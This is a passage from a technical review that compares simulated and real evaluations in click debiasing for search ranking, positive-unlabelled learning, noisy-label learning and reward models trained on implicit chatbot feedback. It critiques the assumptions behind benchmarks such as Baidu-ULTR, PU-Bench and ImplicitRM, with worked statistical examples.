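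All four methods could be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They all compare the same or similar documents at different ranks, which works only if relevance stays the same. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that Baidu probably changes a document's rank in response to the context of the search.

Suppose a page suits 60% of searchers in one city, where the engine ranks it first, and 30% in another, where the engine ranks it second. Even if everybody examines both ranks, the click rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so the methods estimate that the second rank gets half as much attention as the first. IPS would then double the weight of clicks at the second rank, although no correction is needed. This would fit both Zou and colleagues' suspicion of overcorrection and the simulation by Ai and colleagues in which too strong a correction was worse than none.

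The better click predictions don't prove that users have position bias either. If the search engine ranks documents using information missing from the dataset, a document's rank helps to predict clicks even when users have no position bias. Baidu's users probably do have position bias, since eye-tracking studies have found it elsewhere, but its size is less certain than the four estimates suggest.

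### What the simulator leaves out

**Richer user behaviour** is one of two explanations that count against the standard simulator. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that only 1.2% of the sessions with a click in Baidu's log had more than two clicks. They argue that most results on the page are relevant, but users leave once one or two have satisfied them. The simulator doesn't reproduce this effect because it generates each click separately. If all ten results were relevant, its default settings would produce more than two clicks in 62% of searches.

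Yu and colleagues trained on 485,342 Baidu sessions and scored the models against the expert grades:

| Method | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.4769 |
| Naive | 0.4948 |
| IPS, position only | 0.4925 |
| DLA, position only | 0.4952 |
| Propensities that also use clicks elsewhere on the page | 0.5002 |
| Position and the chance of any click on the page (their method) | 0.5020 |
| Unclicked documents at well-examined ranks count as likely irrelevant | 0.4085 |

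Correcting for position alone again made no real difference, while methods that modelled user behaviour more fully gained 1% to 1.5%. The last row is the strongest evidence against the simulator. Under the simulator's default settings, an unclicked document at the first rank is certainly irrelevant, and a missing click at other high ranks is strong evidence of irrelevance. On Baidu, a method that relied on this assumption did much worse than BM25.

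Hager and colleagues had doubted that complex user behaviour could explain the failure, but they relied on earlier studies that were also simulations, in which correcting for position still helped when the simulated users were more complex. Yu and colleagues found gains that suggest richer behaviour is part of the explanation, though the gains are small and the largest came from the method their paper proposes.

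The other explanation is **a strong logging policy**, meaning the engine that produced the log was already very good. A new model then has little room to improve on it. Rank and relevance are also hard to separate, because the relevant documents are nearly always at the top. The simulator's initial ranker, trained on 1% of the labels, is much weaker. In the version by Ai and colleagues, it scored 0.675, compared with 0.740 for a network trained on all the labels.

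The 2025 paper on two-tower models by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke works out when a strong engine does harm. If the model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the data identify it, the best fit predicts the right click probability for every document at every rank where it appears, regardless of how often the engine shows each combination. If the model has the wrong form, reducing some errors increases others. The engine's choices then determine which errors count most, which can distort the estimated position bias.

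Both cases held in simulation. With a correct model and enough variation in the data, the estimates matched the true bias even for the strongest engine. The estimates were inaccurate when a linear model was fitted to non-linear relevance, or when the model had only 100 of the 136 features that the engine used. These errors were larger when the rankings were less random.

Their third failing case came from a flaw in earlier simulations. Other researchers had sorted documents by the expert grades to imitate a strong engine. The features cannot fully predict these grades, so the simulated engine had information that the model lacked. Some of the reported harm from strong engines therefore came from this shortcut. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke avoid it by sorting with a model trained on the features. The shortcut may still be more realistic than their fix, since a commercial engine surely uses information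 that never reaches a public dataset.

This work clarifies the mechanism but cannot show how much it matters on Baidu, because all the simulated clicks follow the two-tower formula. The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from Yu and colleagues, who tried three published methods for separating rank from relevance on Baidu's clicks. The methods scored between 0.4961 and 0.4983, against 0.4948 for the naive model. These gains were statistically significant but very small.

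Researchers still use the position-based model. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) assumes it when deriving methods for learning from clicks. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), on ranking advertisements, proposes measuring position bias by shuffling 1% of displays at random, but in its experiments the researchers instead added position-dependent noise to the training clicks.

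### What the expert grades measure

The last two explanations mainly concern the real test. One is **distribution shift** between the training and test documents. Users saw the first page of results, and only 1.1% of sessions went beyond ten results. For the expert grades, Zou and colleagues took the first 30 candidates from an early stage of the search and then every thirtieth down to number 990, for up to 62 documents per query. Most of these would never have reached the first page. Only 12.7% of the graded queries occur in the training data that Hager and colleagues used for reranking.

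This may explain the success of BM25. Nearly every document on the first page contains the query's words, so word matching does little to predict which ones users will click. But it is very effective at filtering out irrelevant documents among candidates from much further down, which rarely appear in a click-trained model's training data. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, BM25 did worse than the naive model, whose features included a score from a language model built for a 2023 competition, so BM25's success also depends on which features the click-trained models have.

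Distribution shift is a weaker explanation for why debiasing fails, since it affects naive and corrected models alike. But it does reveal another way the simulator makes debiasing easier, by giving even a document at rank 50 a 2% chance of being examined. On Baidu, a document that the engine never displays has a propensity of zero, so IPS cannot correct for its missing clicks.

The remaining explanation is that users and annotators disagree. Baidu's annotators followed an 80-page guideline that rewards recent documents and reserves the top grade for authoritative ones. Zou and colleagues concede that these rules can conflict with what users want. For example, users making medical queries may care more about authority than the general rules allow. A model could therefore match users' preferences more closely without scoring better against the annotators' grades. That would fit the finding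 that the corrections improved click prediction but not the ranking score, although the engine's hidden information could produce the same pattern.

If disagreement between users and experts is the main cause of the failure on Baidu, the failure is stronger evidence against expert grades as a measure than against debiasing. It is also evidence against the simulator, which generates clicks from the experts' grades, so its users can disagree with the experts only by chance. Joachims and colleagues avoided this problem in their live test by letting users decide. Ai and colleagues did not avoid it, but debiasing still helped in their test, so disagreement does not always make debiasing fail.

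Those two commercial logs also differ in how often queries repeat. Ai and colleagues had about 950 sessions per query, while the Baidu sample used for reranking had 1.3. Zou and colleagues' result for frequent queries suggests that repetition helps, but Yu and colleagues' method gained most on rare ones. Baidu-ULTR has no clicks from live users on the new models' rankings, which would be the most direct way to tell whether the corrections failed or succeeded in ways the grades didn't measure.

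## Learning from positive and unlabelled data when researchers hide the labels

Positive-unlabelled learning has no counterpart to Baidu's log, and most of its evidence comes from simulation. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers that proposed new methods. Of these, 39 tested only on *engineered* data, meaning fully labelled datasets in which the researchers hid some positives among the negatives. Nine used only *genuine* data, where the missing labels are unknown, and three used both.

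The rule for hiding labels is the most visible choice in an engineered benchmark. Researchers also decide whether the labelled positives stay in the unlabelled pool and which labels they use to pick the final model. They often don't explain these two decisions, though either can change which method performs best.

### Turning ten classes into two

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, use it in a typical way:

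1. Declare five classes positive and the other five negative. In their Case 1, the positives are aeroplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. In Case 2, they are birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks.
2. Give each positive training image a label with the same probability $c$.
3. Discard all other training labels, so that the remaining positives and all the negatives form one unlabelled pool.
4. Train on the two sets and score the result on test images with their true classes.

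Step 2 satisfies the SCAR assumption by construction. A blurred aeroplane is as likely to get a label as a sharp one, so assuming that the labelled positives are typical cannot lower a method's score. There is also no violation for the SCAR test described earlier to detect. Simulated reactions to chatbot answers can build in the same assumption, as the next section explains.

Saunders and Freitas want these benchmarks to vary more, but mainly in how many positives are hidden. Of the 42 papers with engineered data, nine tried only one proportion, which ranged across the nine from 15% of the positives to all but one of them. They published datasets with 5% to 95% of the positives hidden, in steps of five points. These datasets show how a method copes with fewer labels, but not how it copes when some kinds of positive are less likely to be labelled.

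### Labelling some positives more than others

One common way to build a SAR benchmark is to make the propensity rise with the *probabilistic gap*, the probability that an example is positive minus the probability that it is negative. Clear positives then get labels more often than borderline ones.

In *PU-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that lets users change the labelling rule. They ran 18 methods on eight datasets, for 2,880 evaluations. According to Papernotes' *PU-Bench*, an online summary, the benchmark offers SCAR and three biased rules. One favours clear positives, another favours borderline ones, and the last always picks the positives with the highest scores.

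All of the biased rules count as SAR, but they pose very different problems. Suppose image A has a 0.9 chance of being positive and image B a 0.6 chance. If the rule favours clear positives, with propensities of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, then A gets a label 54% of the time and B 18%. A naive classifier that predicts whether an image is labelled still ranks A above B. Bekker and Davis prove that the ranking is preserved whenever the propensity rises with the gap. If the rule favours borderline positives, with propensities of 0.2 and 0.6, the labelling rates are 18% and 36%, and the naive classifier ranks B above A. A paper that reports success "under SAR" may therefore have tested a bias that leaves the ranking of examples intact.

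Photographs also come without class probabilities, so the researcher has to estimate them with a classifier. An image then counts as clear if the classifier gives one class a high probability, and these may not be the images that people find easy to classify.

Papernotes reports that every method did worse under the biased rules. Methods designed for biased labelling did better than the rest when 5% of positives had labels, but a good SCAR method could beat them when half did. If so, a researcher can make modelling the bias look necessary or pointless by changing how many positives have labels.

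### A labelling model tested on its own data, then on people

Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, tested a method on data from its own model and also on labels from real people. They treat the annotator as someone trying to detect a signal, and model the propensity with a formula from the psychology of perception:

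$$e(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,\sigma(\alpha^\top x + \beta).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its slope and position. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the lowest possible propensity, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ is the chance of missing even an obvious positive. A second logistic curve gives the probability that an example is positive. A simpler version of the method sets $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to zero. This gives the product of two logistic curves discussed earlier, with the same doubt about which curve is the propensity and which is the class probability. This version takes the steeper curve as the class probability, on the assumption that annotators' choices vary more smoothly with the features.

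For the simulation, they drew 500 datasets from the full model, with both rates at 0.05. The real labels came from an experiment in which people saw 1,000 pictures, half of them containing an animal, for a fifth of a second each and pressed a key to say whether there was an animal. An animal picture counts as labelled if the person spotted the animal, so the missing labels are for animals that people actually missed.

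The table shows each method's gain in accuracy over the naive method, in percentage points. The five people appear under the codes from the original experiment.

| Method | Simulation | fsa | mta | sph | hth | mba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | +0.92 | +0.90 | +0.88 | +0.72 | +0.67 | +0.48 |
| Full model | +0.58 | +1.03 | +0.87 | +0.90 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| Standard SCAR correction | +0.15 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
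| Training on the true classes | +6.74 | +6.54 | +4.80 | +4.07 | +3.63 | +2.65 |

The new methods improved results about as much on human labels as on data simulated from their own model. In both settings the gains were small, and most of the loss from missing labels remained. The SCAR correction helped slightly in the simulation but did slightly worse than the naive method for four of the five people, although these differences are too small to mean much.

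The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. In the simulation, Shajarisales and colleagues call one method significantly better than another if it does at least as well in about 55% of the trials, which is a very low threshold. On one of their measures, the full model did not meet that threshold against the naive method.

The researchers' choices also affect the real-data test. Fourteen people took part in the experiment, but the test uses only the five who made the most mistakes. The researchers sensibly left out the others because someone who spots nearly every animal has an almost constant propensity, so SCAR nearly holds. But this also selects the people for whom a model of the bias can help most. The researchers then used the true classes to remove every false alarm, which a real user of the method couldn't do.

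They also resampled the pictures with replacement before splitting them into training and test halves, so on average about 39% of the test pictures also appear in the training half. A naive classifier that memorises a missed animal as a negative would then get the same picture wrong in the test, which could exaggerate the benefit of a correction.

These annotators also had to look at every picture. An experiment on perception therefore can't reproduce labels that are missing because nobody looked, as when a patient has no diagnosis because they never saw a doctor.

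### Taking labelled positives out of the pool

In a *one-sample* scheme, the researcher draws one dataset from the population, labels some of its positives and moves them to a separate set, leaving the rest as the unlabelled pool. Personalised advertising works like this because users click on only some of the adverts that interest them. In a *two-sample* scheme, the labelled positives and the unlabelled pool come from independent draws. To predict wealth from health records, for example, a researcher might take positives from clinics in rich neighbourhoods and unlabelled records from clinics chosen at random.

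The two schemes leave different pools. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the population. In a two-sample scheme, the pool is a sample of the population, so its share of positives is also $\pi$. In a one-sample scheme, a share $c\pi$ of the data leaves the pool, and all of it is positive. What remains is $(1-c)\pi$ positives and $1-\pi$ negatives, so the new share is

$$\bar\pi = \frac{(1-c)\pi}{(1-c)\pi + (1-\pi)} = \frac{(1-c)\pi}{1-c\pi}.$$

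If half of 1,000 images are positive ($\pi = 0.5$) and researchers label half of the positives ($c = 0.5$), 250 positives leave the unlabelled pool. The pool then holds 250 positives and 500 negatives, so one third of it is positive.

This matters because many methods build on an *unbiased risk estimator* that assumes two samples. Write $\ell^+$ for the loss on an example if it is positive and $\ell^-$ for the loss if it is negative. With $n_P$ labelled positives and $n_U$ unlabelled examples, the estimate is

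$$\hat R = \frac{\pi}{n_P}\sum_{\text{labelled}}(\ell^+ - \ell^-) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\ell^- .$$

The second sum treats every example in the pool as negative, which wrongly penalises the positives. The first sum subtracts the expected penalty, assuming that positives make up a share $\pi$ of the pool.

A classifier that gets 80% of positives and 80% of negatives right has a true error of 0.2. On labelled positives, its average $\ell^+ - \ell^-$ is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and half of that is −0.3. In a two-sample pool, it classifies 50% of the images as positive, so the estimate is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is correct. In the one-sample pool, it classifies only 40% as positive because the pool contains fewer positives, so the estimate drops to 0.1, half the true error.

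The general formula for the bias, from Wang and colleagues, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - R = (\bar\pi - \pi)\left(\mathbb{E}_+[\ell^-] - \mathbb{E}_-[\ell^-]\right),$$

where $R$ is the true risk and the two averages on the right are over positives and negatives. In the example, this is (1/3 − 1/2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.1.

When $\pi$ is 0.5, this bias doesn't change which of two classifiers has the lower estimated error rate. Training is more vulnerable because networks minimise a smoother loss, usually the logistic loss, for which $\ell^-$ grows without limit as an example's score rises. The estimator subtracts more of this penalty than the pool contains, so a network can keep lowering its estimated risk just by raising the scores of positives. The scores of similar-looking negatives will tend to rise too. The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. In Case 1, five of the six two-sample methods had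 higher recall than precision, so they found most positives but also called many negatives positive.

Putting the labelled positives back into the pool when computing the second sum fixes the problem, because the pool is then a sample of the population again. This gives the same estimate as the weighted formula for clicks in the first section, with $e(x) = c$.

Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023) reported in *Single-sample versus case-control sampling schemes for Positive Unlabeled data* that mismatched sampling schemes do harm, and Bekker and Davis warned that users of these methods must always check which scheme applies. Wang and colleagues later presented the problem as a new discovery.

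### Seventeen algorithms, with and without the correction

Wang and colleagues measured the damage by comparing 17 algorithms on four datasets, two of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, whose classes are easy to tell apart) and two of characters (USPS and Letter). Each dataset has two versions with different positive classes. All the data follow the field's usual one-sample scheme, but six of the algorithms assume two samples. The next table gives their test accuracy in per cent on the photographs, before and after the correction.

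| Algorithm | CIFAR-10, Case 1 | CIFAR-10, Case 2 | ImageNette, Case 1 | ImageNette, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2 → 85.9 | 66.2 → 77.2 | 71.1 → 75.0 | 60.4 → 72.6 |
| nnPU | 82.0 → 85.5 | 74.3 → 77.7 | 75.6 → 76.5 | 69.8 → 74.4 |
| nnPU-GA | 84.3 → 85.8 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 75.7 → 77.7 | 72.2 → 72.3 |
| PUSB | 81.5 → 86.2 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 72.7 → 76.4 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| VPU | 84.9 → 86.4 | 77.0 → 77.7 | 56.4 → 77.5 | 70.4 → 76.3 |
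| Dist-PU | 81.6 → 87.1 | 73.5 → 72.6 | 70.4 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 60.4 |

The correction improves accuracy in 22 of the 24 comparisons, sometimes by more than ten points. Both exceptions involve Dist-PU, whose results varied a lot between runs, so Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they write that the correction consistently helps.

The correction also changes the ranking. In Case 1 on CIFAR-10, Dist-PU moves from tenth place among the 17 algorithms to first. The oldest method, uPU from 2015, moves from thirteenth to sixth, 1.2 points behind Dist-PU. The uncorrected results therefore exaggerate how far a decade of research has advanced beyond uPU, because much of the gap came from how the researchers built the pool.

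Another sign of the problem is that two-sample methods got worse as the number of labelled positives grew, even though more labels should help. When half of the population is positive, the share of positives in the unlabelled pool falls from 47% if a tenth of them are labelled to 33% if half are, so the estimator's assumption becomes steadily more wrong.

After correction, a different algorithm won each of the four versions in the table: Dist-PU, PUSB, P³MIX-C and CVIR. On CIFAR-10, changing the positive classes while keeping the same photographs and labelling rule moved Dist-PU from first place in Case 1 to twelfth in Case 2.

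The benchmark uses only SCAR labelling, although several of the algorithms it tests, including LBE and PUe, are designed to handle biased labelling. LBE and PUe scored 82.7% and 77.9% in Case 1 on CIFAR-10, below the leaders. These scores are a reasonable indication of how much performance the two methods lose when labelling is unbiased, but they don't show how the methods would compare on data with the bias they model.

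### Choosing the model with labels nobody has

Training a network produces many candidate models. Wang and colleagues tried ten settings for each algorithm and saved results every 100 steps over 20,000 steps, which gives about 2,000 candidates per algorithm on each data split. Many papers choose one by its accuracy on a validation set with oracle labels, negatives included, but a user who had such labels could use them for ordinary supervised training.

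They propose two substitutes. *Proxy accuracy* needs only labelled positives, unlabelled data and the value of $\pi$:

$$\text{PA} = 2\pi \times (\text{share of positives called positive}) + (\text{share of all examples called negative}).$$

For the classifier that is right 80% of the time, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Subtracting $\pi$ gives 0.8, the true accuracy. Since $\pi$ is the same for every candidate, the most accurate model has the best expected score. In a one-sample scheme, "all examples" has to include the labelled positives, for the same reason as before.

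*Proxy AUC* measures how often a labelled positive scores above an unlabelled example. Hidden positives in the unlabelled pool pull this number towards one half, but equally for every model, so the ranking of models doesn't change. Computing proxy AUC doesn't require $\pi$.

In Case 1 on CIFAR-10, selecting models with oracle labels instead of proxy accuracy raised accuracy by one or two points for most algorithms. Holistic-PU, however, reached 81.8% with oracle labels and 50.2% with proxy accuracy, which is no better than random guessing. A paper that used oracle labels would present Holistic-PU as a respectable method, but a user without those labels would have no way to find the better version.

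The proxies used to select a model have to match the goal. Proxy AUC ignores the threshold a classifier uses to separate positives from negatives. The P³MIX-E model selected by proxy AUC ranked images very well, with an AUC of 92.6%, but it classified every image as positive, so its accuracy was 50%.

Both proxies also assume SCAR, because they treat the labelled positives in the validation set as typical. If annotators label mainly easy positives, proxy accuracy will favour models that find easy positives. The proxies remove an unrealistic source of information from the benchmark, but on real data they work only if the labelling is unbiased or the user can correct for the bias. Wang and colleagues criticise PU-Bench for assuming a validation set with true labels, but PU-Bench varies the labelling rule and their own benchmark does not.

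### Genuine or engineered data

Saunders and Freitas argue that engineered data give a more robust test than genuine data, because precision and recall can be calculated exactly on a fully labelled test set. Genuine data have no labelled negatives, so even recall can be estimated only under the SCAR assumption. Five of the papers in their review reported a score on genuine data without mentioning this limitation.

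Measuring recall only on diagnosed patients can make a worse classifier look better. Suppose 100 patients have a severe form of a disease and 100 have a mild form, and doctors diagnose 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. One classifier finds every severe case and no mild ones. Its apparent recall is 80%, because it finds 80 of the 100 diagnosed patients, but its true recall is 50%. Another classifier finds 70% of each group, so its apparent and true recall are both 70%.

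Engineered data avoid this error in scoring. But the training data usually still satisfy SCAR, because the researcher hides positives at random. A method that relies on SCAR is then scored accurately, but on a problem where its assumption holds. Saunders and Freitas acknowledge that using engineered data assumes good results will carry over to genuine data, and they recommend using both kinds. In *Automated Machine Learning for Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2024), they repeat the case for engineered data and test their systems on 20 real-world datasets, each in three engineered versions.

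Their ideal is to train on genuine data and then find out the true classes of the unlabelled examples, or at least of those the model is confident are positive. Checking only the confident predictions measures precision, but not how many positives the model missed. That is enough for a laboratory choosing a few genes for expensive experiments, but a bank looking for fraud would also have to check a random sample of the remaining transactions to estimate what it missed.

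### Human labels in neighbouring tasks

Researchers in other areas of weak supervision have collected the human labels that most positive-unlabelled benchmarks lack. The clearest comparison is with *noisy labels*, where every example has a label but some labels are wrong. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. About 18% of individual workers' labels were wrong. A harder version, "Worst", uses a wrong label for every image that at least one worker mislabelled, which gives an error rate of 40%.

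They then made synthetic labels with the same average error pattern. If people labelled 25% of trucks as cars, 25% of trucks were also labelled as cars in the synthetic data, but these trucks were chosen at random. This resembles SCAR because the chance of an error depends only on the image's class. Human errors also depended on other features of the image. For example, workers gave different wrong labels to different visual types of deer photographs, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that human errors were independent of the image.

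Eight methods have published results on both human and synthetic labels. The accuracies below are for the 40% error rate. Each figure in the synthetic column is the accuracy on human labels plus the gap that Wei and colleagues report.

| Method | Synthetic labels | Human labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-Mix | 92.9 | 92.6 | 1 → 1 |
| Negative-LS | 87.0 | 83.0 | 2 → 4 |
| Forward T | 86.9 | 79.8 | 3 → 7 |
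| No correction | 86.7 | 77.7 | 4 → 8 |
| Peer Loss | 86.7 | 82.0 | 5 → 6 |
| F-Div | 86.7 | 82.5 | 5 → 5 |
| Co-teaching+ | 85.9 | 83.3 | 7 → 3 |
| CAL | 85.8 | 85.4 | 8 → 2 |

On synthetic labels, only Divide-Mix stands out. The other seven methods are within 1.2 points of each other, with ordinary training, which uses no correction, in the middle. On human labels, the same seven spread over nearly eight points, and ordinary training comes last. The simulation made most corrections look useless, though they added several points on human labels. The opposite happened on Baidu, where corrections that did well in simulation failed on real clicks.

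The changes are consistent with what the methods assume. Forward T corrects for a fixed table of error rates between classes, which is how the synthetic labels were generated, and it lost seven points on human labels. CAL, designed for errors that vary between images, lost less than half a point. Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorise human mistakes more easily than random ones, probably because people tend to mislabel images that look like another class.

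The researchers partly constructed the "Worst" labels, since no single worker produced them. But the result is similar with the first worker's labels, which have an error rate of 17%. CAL ranks second on these labels, up from seventh on synthetic labels, and Forward T ranks seventh, down from second.

The result does not hold on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There, human and synthetic labels gave accuracies within about 1.3 points of each other for all eight methods, and the top three methods and the bottom one were the same. Both experiments used the same procedure, so a simulator that predicts rankings well on one dataset can fail on another.

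*Complementary labels* are weaker still, because each one names a class that the image does *not* belong to. Researchers who simulate these labels usually draw them uniformly and without mistakes. *CLImage* (2023) introduced four sets of such labels from Mechanical Turk workers. According to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026), each worker saw an image with four randomly chosen classes and picked one that did not fit. On CIFAR-10, 3.93% of the answers wrongly named the true class. Workers picking at random would make this mistake 10% of the time, since the true class is among the four candidates 40% of the time and they would then pick it a quarter of the time.

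Even here, the researchers shaped the mechanism. Workers could choose only from the four randomly selected classes on the screen, which limited how far their preferences could skew the labels. Workers who saw all ten classes might have chosen the same obvious ones much more often.

The CLImage team also used simulation to decide what to collect. They had planned to gather labels for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but preliminary tests showed that the best algorithms could not learn a useful classifier even from uniform, error-free synthetic labels. They collected labels for sets with 10 and 20 classes instead.

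## Reward models trained on simulated and real user feedback

Chatbot developers train a reward model to score answers as a stand-in for human judgement, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The training labels usually come from paid annotators. Copies, clicks and emoji reactions would be much cheaper, and several teams have trained reward models on them. Some of these teams simulated this feedback and others collected it from live products, so researchers can check what the simulated users leave out.

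The main simulated case is ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues (not the team that compared 17 positive-unlabelled algorithms) designed for the copied answers described at the start. It targets the difference in propensity between factual questions and open-ended chat. Standard positive-unlabelled methods assume a single propensity, and standard debiasing methods need observed dislikes. ImplicitRM is meant to work without that assumption or that data.

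### Four groups and one loss

ImplicitRM divides answers into four groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was going to react. Users copy answers from only one group. The last two columns of the table show how the uncopied answers would divide among the other three groups in two of the worlds from the earlier click example, both with a click rate of 0.4.

| Group | $Y^*$ | $T$ | $Y$ | Share of zeros if relevance is 0.8, propensity 0.5 | Share of zeros if relevance is 0.5, propensity 0.8 |
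|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Two small networks estimate the relevance $\hat r$ and the propensity $\hat p$ of each answer. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

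$$w = \frac{\hat r\,(1-\hat p)}{1-\hat r\,\hat p}.$$

For a copied answer, $w$ is 1. The preference network then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[w_i \log \hat r_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-\hat r_i)\right],$$

which is the usual loss for yes/no labels with $w$ in place of the true label. An uncopied answer therefore counts partly as liked and partly as disliked. The propensity network has a matching loss, and training alternates between computing the weights and updating both networks.

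Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. That condition assumes that most of the problem is already solved, because anyone who had the correct weights could calculate the relevance that the model is supposed to learn. In the first world in the table, the correct weight for an uncopied answer is 2/3, and averaging over all users gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, which is the relevance.

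Those weights cannot be estimated from the copies, because the copies determine only the product of relevance and propensity. The weights from the second world fit the same log equally well and give a relevance of 0.5. The objective is also symmetric, since both networks read the same features and have the same layer sizes, and exchanging $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ exchanges their losses. It therefore does not determine which network learns the preferences.

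### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues took their true labels from three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers with helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. UltraFeedback has scores from 1 to 10, assigned by GPT-4. PKU-SafeRLHF has scores from 0 to 3 for the severity of an answer's potential harm. The researchers split each scale at its median into liked and disliked, simulated the copies, and tested against the full labels. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

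| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best debiasing method | 0.179 (SDR) | 0.365 (SDR) | 0.709 (MultiIPS) |
| Best rival of any kind | 0.279 (nnPU) | 0.475 (SelectMix) | 0.754 (LaGAM) |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM has the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, 0.03 to 0.05 above the next-best method. The ranking depends on the measure, since SelectMix, a method for noisy labels, has a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

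Wang and colleagues took their default features from a frozen, existing reward model, so those features probably separated good answers from bad ones before the researchers made any simulated copy of the data. That separation does not explain the whole gain, because ImplicitRM still raised $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.42–0.61 to 0.69–0.81 with five general-purpose language models in the reward model's place.

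Surprisingly for a benchmark about uneven propensities, the strongest competing methods do not model propensities, and nnPU explicitly assumes SCAR, meaning that every liked answer has the same chance of a label. This assumption does no harm here because of how the simulator works.

### The simulated propensities are constant

The appendix sets the probability that a user reacts to $0.5^{\,1-Y^*}$. This is 1 for a liked answer and 0.5 for a disliked one. Wang and colleagues then mask liked answers at random until a share $\alpha$ of them still has positive feedback. Take 1,000 liked and 1,000 disliked answers, with $\alpha = 0.3$:

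1. All 1,000 users who liked their answer react, as do about 500 of those who disliked theirs.
2. A copy requires both a reaction and a liked answer, so there are 1,000 copies, one for each liked answer. At this point the feedback is identical to the true labels.
3. Random masking removes 700 of the copies. The learner receives 300 ones and 1,700 zeros.

As with the disliked films in the first section, the propensity of disliked answers has no effect on the feedback, so replacing 0.5 with 0.1 or 0.9 would leave the training data unchanged. For liked answers,

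$$P(Y=1 \mid Y^*=1, x) = 1 \times \alpha = \alpha,$$

whatever the features $x$ are. The observed data are therefore SCAR. A liked factual answer and a liked comforting reply are equally likely to keep their copies, so the simulator lacks the difference that motivated the method.

This derivation assumes that Wang and colleagues split the scores into liked and disliked before they computed the reaction probabilities, though the appendix does not state the order explicitly. An earlier version of the paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* (2026), supports this reading by defining the preference as 0 or 1. If they had instead rescaled the scores from 0 to 1, a HelpSteer answer with 3 points out of 4 would have a propensity of 0.84 before masking, compared with 1 for an answer with 4 points. That would depart mildly from SCAR, and the departure would depend on the answer's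 quality, not on the kind of conversation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of positive-unlabelled methods to the methods' assumption that every unlabelled answer is equally likely to be positive. Under SCAR, however, this probability can vary with the answer's relevance. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an unlabelled answer has a 0.82 probability of being positive when its relevance is 0.9, and a 0.05 probability when its relevance is 0.1.

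### Where the gains could come from

A naive model can rank SCAR data correctly, but its scores are too low, here by a factor of $\alpha$. $R^2$ penalises low scores heavily, and the two error measures that Wang and colleagues report alongside it also depend on the level of the scores. A method can therefore do much better than the naive model just by raising its predictions.

ImplicitRM could achieve a higher $R^2$ than the naive model without separating preference from propensity. If its two networks started equal and stayed equal, each would settle at the square root of the copy rate, which is always higher than the copy rate. Suppose half the answers are liked, the features identify them perfectly, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The naive model scores liked answers at 0.5 and has an $R^2$ of 0.5. The square-root solution scores them at 0.71 and has an $R^2$ of 0.83, although it has learned nothing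 about who reacts. Dividing the naive predictions by $\alpha$ would give an $R^2$ of 1. The real networks start from random weights, so they may not follow this path exactly. A naive baseline with rescaled predictions would show how much of the gain comes from rescaling alone.

In an ablation study, Wang and colleagues disabled parts of the method. Freezing the propensity network lowered $R^2$ by 0.09 to 0.14, which they take as evidence that propensities differ between answers. But in their simulator, liked answers all have the same propensity. $R^2$ more likely fell because the frozen network had the wrong constant. If an untrained network outputs about 0.5 and the true $\alpha$ is 0.2, the best-fitting relevance for an answer that everyone likes is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 instead of 1. Fixing the propensity at $\alpha$ would better test whether the method gains anything from letting it vary.

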